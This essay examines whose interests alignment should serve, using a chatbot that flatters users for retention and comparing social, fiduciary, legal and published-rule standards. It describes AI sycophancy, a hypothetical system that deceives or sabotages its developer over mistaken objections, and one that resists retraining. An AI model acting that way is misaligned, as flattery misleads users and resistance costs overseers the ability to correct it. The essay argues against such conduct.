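Calling sycophancy a technical defect implies that engineers should fix it. That description is right when the developer wants an honest model but doesn't know how to train one. Christiano accepts that RLHF can leave a model with behaviour that looks fine but is bad. A person grading an answer about a stranger's marriage may prefer confident reassurance because they can't tell that it is groundless. A charity with no interest in retaining users would have the same problem.

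Describing a model's flattery as a training defect hides a business decision once the developer has a less flattering version and keeps the more flattering one because users return to it more often. With GPT-4o, the unwanted flattery that came out of training was a defect, but launching the HH version and later restoring GPT-4o were decisions the company would have had to make however good its training methods were.

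Researchers who report that a technique halves sycophancy have shown that a fix exists, but readers still need to know whether anyone has deployed it and how it affected user retention. If a developer praises the technique in a paper but leaves it out of the product, the developer has chosen to keep the sycophancy it would have removed.

Technical work can help even when the developer doesn't care about the harm. Suppose researchers find a free way to halve the harm at every level of e in the numerical model. The firm still chooses e = 6 and earns 36, but harm falls from 36 to 18, so total welfare rises from 0 to 18. In the original model, 18 is the highest total welfare that any choice of e could achieve. An indifferent firm has no reason to reject such a fix, and good publicity might be enough to make it adopt one.

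But this works only if the harm is a by-product. Facebook removed the angry reaction from its formula without any apparent loss of activity. If flattery itself brings people back, a technique that removes it will cost the firm money, and the firm will have a reason not to use the technique.

### What researchers could do differently

Researchers could start by saying whose intentions their system follows. "Human preferences" may mean those of a contractor following the developer's instructions, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, or a business that writes the system prompt. In the flight experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 83% of the time from the booking company's point of view, but only 17% from that of a traveller who wanted the cheap flight. A paper that reported a single "alignment score" would have to pick one point of view, and readers should know which. If people within a company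 disagree, researchers could name the team or document that set the target.

Researchers could also report effects on people who are neither the user nor the developer. A test of relationship advice could include conversations in which the answer most pleasing to the user would be unfair to an absent partner, and separately score how the model treats that partner. This would add little work to an existing test. Polarisation is much harder to measure in a single conversation, and expecting every training paper to try would be unreasonable. Researchers could instead state which groups they did not study, so that readers don't assume those groups were unharmed.

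Finally, researchers could say who is likely to use a method and how they might misuse it. Critch asks technical staff to form explicit "social models" of how people will apply their ideas. For a preference model, a sentence or two might be enough to warn that a companion app could replace human judgements with conversation length. Researchers could then compare the method's benefit to safety with its benefit to products in general. Christiano applied a similar standard as a funder when he asked for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI as a whole.

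A statement like this would not stop a company from using the method, and researchers will often guess wrong about how people will apply their work. In 2017, few people could have predicted that a company would use RLHF to train a chatbot on the approval of hundreds of millions of users. Researchers will find the statement hardest to write when their employer is the company most likely to misuse the method, so journals and funders may have to ask for it.

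## Other standards of success, and who would set them

If a system can do what its developer wants and still harm people, the developer's wishes are a poor measure of success. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several other measures, and a single case makes them easiest to compare. Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot, one plain-spoken and one that flatters. More users return to the flattering version each month, so the company launches it. The table gives invented figures, per 100 users, for how the launch changes each group's welfare.

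| Group | Change in welfare |
| --- | --- |
| The developer, through extra revenue | +10 |
| 98 users who enjoy the praise | +98 |
| 2 users who make a bad decision because of it | −60 |
| Partners and relatives drawn into quarrels | −50 |
| Total | −2 |

By the developer's standard, the launch is a success.

### What almost everyone would agree on

In the ideal version of Korinek and Balwit's social alignment, society has a complete ranking of the options and runs the system itself. A social welfare function gives each option a score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, so it gives the flattering version a slightly lower score. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of whoever ends up worst off. If that is one of the two misled users, it also gives the flattering version a lower score. But if the relatives lost 40 instead of 50,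 the total would be +8, and only the utilitarian function would score the flattering version higher.

Society would therefore have to agree on a function, and it may not even have a consistent ranking to put into one. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who enjoy warmth | Flatter everyone | Let users choose | Be plain with everyone |
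| People who fear dependence | Be plain with everyone | Flatter everyone | Let users choose |
| People who value freedom | Let users choose | Be plain with everyone | Flatter everyone |

The people who fear dependence put choice last because they expect vulnerable users to pick the strongest flattery available. When the groups vote on two options at a time, plainness beats flattery, flattery beats choice, and choice beats plainness, each by two groups to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

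Arrow's theorem shows that a cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. When there are at least three options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking for society while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must respect any preference that everybody shares, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and not let one person dictate every result.

Korinek and Balwit get around this by requiring only a partial ordering, in which society does not have to rank every pair of options, so Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle. For example, if there were a fourth option, a chatbot that flatters people most when they are in a mental health crisis, and all three groups put it last, society would rank the other three options above it but would not rank those three against each other. A system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict this partial ordering.

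Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, since a few people dissent from almost anything. This could allow circles again, but only in unusual cases. In a circle of k options, each person's ranking can support at most k − 1 of the k steps, so if at least 90% of people must agree with every step, a circle needs at least ten options.

A partial ordering, however, leaves a lot undecided. It rules out the chatbot that preys on people in crisis, but the company can go on flattering everyone else. Korinek and Balwit consider some freedom of this kind valuable in itself, and they leave the remaining conflicts to political institutions. They also expect larger groups to agree on less. A developer could therefore meet this standard and keep most of the retention it gains from flattery, because people disagree about ordinary flattery. They might agree more if they first saw evidence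 of its effects, so a fair survey would have to include such evidence.

### Principles that are fair to everyone affected

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The choice matters for the flattering chatbot because users' return visits reveal a preference for it, but the two misled users would probably not want flattery if they knew how it would harm them. To settle such questions, Gabriel looks for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than trying to find the true moral principles.

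He considers three ways of finding them. People could start from ideas that many moral traditions share, such as human rights. They could ask which principles someone would choose without knowing their place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views through voting or a similar method.

The second approach gives a fairly clear answer. Someone who might turn out to be a happy user, a misled one, an investor or an angry sister could accept a chatbot that praises people who ask for it, but would have less reason to accept one that flatters everyone without telling them. This method does not remove all disagreement, because a person who likes taking risks might still accept the second chatbot, since 98 of the 100 users enjoy themselves.

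*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) uses this approach to criticise two popular targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It argues that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. It argues that the right target is whatever principles come out of a fair process.

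The four parties they consider are the system, the user, the developer and society, which also underlie the six failure modes described earlier. The developer's claim counts, since its revenue pays for the service. But the developer would have to give the misled users and the relatives a reason they could accept, and higher retention is not such a reason, even if the total in the table were +2.

A fair process also needs someone to organise it, choose the participants and decide what evidence they see. If the developer does all of this, it can influence the result even if it writes none of the principles.

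### The duties of a fiduciary

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who makes decisions about another person's interests and has to put those interests first. Lange argues that the developer of an assistant that people use for months is in this position. It controls features that affect their welfare, they can't check what it does, and they come to rely on it. A developer that builds an assistant to seem attentive and caring has also implicitly undertaken to act for its users, even if the terms of service deny it. Four duties follow:

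- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interests, or an advertiser's, ahead of the user's.
- **Care:** it must make competent decisions and find out what it needs to know to make them.
- **Good faith:** it must change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship the user has invested in.
- **Candour:** it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including important changes to the assistant.

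The flattering version breaches loyalty even if it never hurts anyone, so the 98 contented users are no defence. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict.

Lange distinguishes metrics by what they measure. A metric that tracks benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for that benefit, so relying on it is at first a failure of care. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the developer learns that optimizing for satisfaction rewards flattery but leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. A retention metric tied to revenue is a conflict of interest from the start.

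Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it does not affect their judgement, and if that fails they must cease the activity. A chatbot company could eliminate the conflict by finding a source of revenue that does not depend on retention. Or it could try to neutralise the conflict by separating the team responsible for retention from the people who design the training, and by having outsiders review their decisions. Lange warns that neutralising the conflict is harder here than in finance. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a chatbot's engagement metric is closely tied to what its training rewards. If the company cannot separate the two, the fiduciary standard requires it to cease the activity.

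That could rule out a large part of the industry, though Lange does allow developers to make a profit and consider commercial factors. In Lange's view, they breach loyalty only when they sacrifice the user's interests for their own. How many developers this ruled out would depend on how strictly a reviewer judged such breaches.

The duty of care deals well with firms that prefer not to know about the harm they cause. Under Lange's account, a developer that could detect a gradual harm and doesn't look for it is already in breach. If it says monitoring would be too expensive, independent reviewers should be able to check its costs and publish what they find. Lange admits that monitoring also has a downside for users, because the developer has to watch them more closely.

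The duties can also conflict. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, care for vulnerable users was a reason to act quickly, but candour was a reason to give advance notice and a reasonable transition.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries. They doubt that a company can be loyal to users when its business depends on exploiting their attention, or that anyone could enforce a duty of loyalty across millions of relationships. They also worry that the label would make stronger measures seem unnecessary. Lange responds by limiting the duties to long-term assistants, asking for changes inside companies, and presenting the duties as an addition to regulation. This answers the worry about stronger measures, at least on paper, but does less about enforcement, because a company that breached its duty of loyalty would be setting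 up its own safeguards.

Fiduciary duties also protect only the user. The relatives in the example lose 50, and a perfectly loyal assistant might leave them worse off by taking the user's side more skilfully.

### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single pass mark. A system can be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with another, so he would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. He describes three "axes" along which misalignment arises:

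- **Objectives:** what the system optimises may be a poor substitute for what people want from it.
- **Information:** people may be unable to see or verify what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** the people with a stake in the system may want different things.

This helps identify the right remedy for the flattering chatbot. If the company wants to be useful and has mistaken return visits for usefulness, the problem is on the objectives axis and a better metric might solve it. If the company simply wants return visits, the metric is working. The problem is then on the principals axis, and the people who are losing out need some power over the decision. Both cases also involve an information problem, because users can't tell from their own chats whether the chatbot praises everybody.

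Fixing a problem on one axis can make another axis worse. A company that consults relatives as well as users will find it harder to write a clear objective, and a better measure of welfare may require data and methods that are harder for outsiders to check. LaCroix expects these problems to grow as systems become more general and affect more people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, whose narrow task, predicting the structure of proteins, is one few people dispute.

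He concludes that institutions have to manage misalignment continuously, and that affected people must be able to challenge the institutions' decisions. In the example, the institutions would have to ask whether sparing two users and some relatives is worth the pleasure that 98 others would lose. Asking his question is a good way to stop a developer from reporting one flattering average. But it doesn't settle what is "enough", and a developer left to decide that will probably choose a convenient level.

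He counts users as "shareholders", along with the companies that build and profit from a system, and calls everyone it affects "stakeholders". The two groups overlap, but a reader who looks only for conflict between them could miss a developer that exploits its own users, since both are "shareholders".

### The law as a model of good conduct

Legislators and judges have spent centuries deciding what people who act for others owe them. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes that developers train AI systems to follow these standards, even where the law does not yet bind the systems directly. He treats the law as a source of guidance as well as a way to judge conduct. It can show a system how to stay within its authority, whom to serve, how to interpret instructions and which methods to avoid.

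Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to book a hotel room, and one hotel pays OpenAI a higher commission. A human agent could accept a commission after disclosing it, but could not choose a worse room because of it. An assistant trained on the law of agency would behave the same way. It would also refuse to get a cheaper rate by blackmailing the hotelier, even if the user didn't mind.

Boeglin's best argument is that democratic legislatures and courts write this standard, not the developer. They have to produce actual decisions, which give a model many worked examples to learn from. He also argues that lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is ethical, and notes that American appeal courts uphold over 90% of district court decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeal courts often defer to the judge who heard the case.

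How the law would judge flattery depends on the relationship. A stranger who recommends a holiday resort does not become your agent, and a chatbot that only talks might owe its users equally little. Once it handles their money or makes bookings for them, it should put their interests first, and flattering them for the developer's benefit would be disloyal. But if a capable adult asks for praise, an agent should normally follow the instruction rather than its own view of what is good for them. Boeglin makes an exception for people with diminished capacity. He thinks a human fiduciary would probably have had to stop playing along with the 14-year-old who died after talking to a Character.AI chatbot.

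Developers could also draw on the law when designing rewards. Boeglin would reward a travel assistant for the customer's satisfaction after the trip rather than for completing the booking. Courts sometimes make wrongdoers give up everything they gained, and a developer could similarly give a model no reward for success it achieved by deception. With a chatbot, the developer might not reward return visits won by flattery, and might ask users a month later whether the advice was good.

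The main weakness of the law as a standard is that most flattery is legal. Boeglin accepts that the law is incomplete and suggests, among other things, that a system should follow its principal's ethical views where the law has gaps. The principal might be the user, the company deploying the system or the developer. If it is the developer, the developer's wishes again guide the system in those gaps. Laws can also be unjust, and Boeglin is concerned that a system could learn discrimination from the laws of countries that practise it.

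The table compares the five approaches. Most of the tests are illustrations of how someone might apply them.

| Standard | Who decides | A possible test | When the flattering version could pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social alignment (Korinek and Balwit) | The public, preferably through a democratic process | Show a representative sample the options and their effects, and look for near-universal agreement | Informed people disagree about it |
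| Fair principles (Gabriel and Keeling) | The participants in a fair process | Score the answers separately for users and for other people they affect | Users choose the flattery, and relatives are protected |
| Fiduciary duties (Lange) | The developer, checked by independent reviewers | Inspect the reasons for choosing this version | The developer chose it for the users' benefit |
| "Aligned enough" (LaCroix) | Institutions that affected people can challenge | Report gains and losses for each group | Those institutions accept the trade-off |
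| Law (Boeglin) | Legislators and courts | Give the model cases whose legal answers are known | A capable user asks for praise |

Only Lange's test requires information from inside the company. An outsider could run the other four on the finished product, but those tests would miss a developer that chose a harmless version for a bad reason and may choose a harmful one next time.

### The rules that developers publish

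Developers also write standards for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. The table describes the constitution as first published and the Model Spec as it stood in December 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertising. Either company may have changed its wording since.

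| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. People should return to it as they would to a friend who does them good. | The assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. |
| Flattery | Claude should not flatter users or be sycophantic. | The assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or always agree. |
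| The company's revenue | Claude should consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic. Otherwise, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice. | The assistant must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. |
| Refusing the developer | Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request from Anthropic. It may not lie, sabotage work, or resist shutdown or retraining. | The most basic rules outrank even OpenAI's own system messages. The assistant must not enforce morality on its own initiative or evade shutdown. |

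The flattering chatbot breaks both sets of rules. HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, broke the company's rule against sycophancy. That rule covered how the model should behave, but people still decided whether to launch it. Similarly, a rule against pursuing revenue can stop a model from steering a user towards a subscription, but it doesn't prevent the company from comparing ten versions of the model and keeping the one that earns the most.

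The developer also decides how to apply its rules. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the data used to train models on preferences. For example, kindness and honesty can conflict when a user shares a bad poem. Whoever trains the model has to settle thousands of such cases, and could settle most of them in favour of praise without changing the published principles. Razeghi adds that an audit using a fixed set of responses can miss failures that appear only in a model's answers after deployment. An auditor who wants to detect flattery therefore needs answers from the deployed model.

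Another question is what entitles a company to make these choices. In a 2025 article summarised by MINT, a research group that studies AI and moral philosophy, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing, RLHF nor training on a written constitution gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. Good motives would not solve this. Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants or fail to notice that it has changed.

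A developer can also change its rules when they become expensive. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and OpenAI withdrew its assurance that partnerships did not affect product recommendations. Or it can keep a rule but limit which models the rule covers. Anthropic's constitution, for example, applies to its general-access models but not to every specialised one.

Publishing these documents still helps, because users can now compare the product with the company's own words, and plaintiffs have begun to cite the Model Spec in court. Before, a company could say that a flattering chatbot was working as designed, and an outsider would have had trouble disagreeing. Companies would find it harder to weaken the documents quietly if they gave notice of changes and recorded their reasons, as Lange recommends for changes to an assistant. But this pressure falls mostly on companies that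 promise more, since outsiders have less to hold the others to.

### Why a power to overrule the developer is dangerous

Building AI systems that can overrule their developers could protect against developers who are bad principals, but these systems could also overrule good developers, and they would have to rely on their own judgement to tell the two apart.

Suppose a developer gives a system 1,000 instructions, ten of which are seriously harmful. The system objects to nine of the ten, but also wrongly objects to 2% of the other 990, so about 20 of its 29 objections are mistakes. If the system only declines to help, the developer can explain the instruction, ask someone else or correct the system. If it deceives the developer or sabotages the work, it does so about 20 times in response to instructions it was wrong to object to.

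The worst case is a system that training has left with bad values. The developer's most important instruction is then to accept retraining, which the system may well judge harmful. The more power the system has to act on that judgement, the harder the original error is to correct.

Anthropic's constitution deals with this by saying that Claude can refuse as a "conscientious objector" but should not undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it, even when Claude is confident that it is right. The document says that Anthropic has the final say because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise. Human professionals can also refuse some instructions. Boeglin notes that a lawyer may generally withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, and an agent need not do anything criminal. Neither has a general right to take over the client's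 affairs.

Refusal is most useful when an order is plainly terrible and the developer needs the system's help to carry it out, such as an order to plan an illegal seizure of power. If the developer then gives the order to someone else, the refusal has still delayed it, and more people may have learned of it. But a determined developer can retrain the system until it stops refusing. The system could prevent this only by resisting retraining, which would bring back the larger danger of an AI that people can't correct.

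A model's ability to refuse orders does almost nothing to prevent the flattering chatbot, because nobody orders it to flatter. The company runs A/B tests and keeps the version that retains the most users, and a model can't refuse to be selected this way. By the time a finished model could object, training has already shaped its idea of what counts as helpful praise.

### Who should control the objective

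Someone outside the company needs authority over the objective or the metric to influence that choice. A regulator or an independent board could require approval before a company trains a chatbot on retention, or could block a version that harms a particular group. This is the most direct remedy, and it gives people like the relatives in the example a way to be heard. It also keeps people able to correct the system.

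Outsiders can be bad principals too. A regulator may know less than the company, move too slowly or come to depend on the industry it supervises. A government might want a chatbot that flatters its leaders. It therefore seems safer to let an outside body veto an objective than to let it write one. With a veto, a harmful objective goes ahead only if both the company and the outside body accept it, though the public loses any good product that the outsiders wrongly block.

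The alternative is to leave the developer in control and make it pay for the harm. The developer knows the system best and can fix it fastest, and a court knows whom to hold responsible. Boeglin suggests that liability could depend on whom the system is aligned with. If it serves only its user and carries out the user's wishes correctly, the user might be liable for harm to others. If it still serves its developer to a significant degree, the developer should be liable. The users in the example didn't ask for flattery and the developer profited from it, so the developer would pay.

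Liability works better for the two misled users, who might be able to prove their losses, than for the relatives, and it can't fully deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company. An outside veto is more useful for the relatives and for such a disaster, and refusal by the system adds some protection against the disaster. For ordinary flattery, a sensible arrangement would leave the developer free to correct its model, hold it liable for provable harm, and let outsiders see the A/B results while there is still time to stop the launch.
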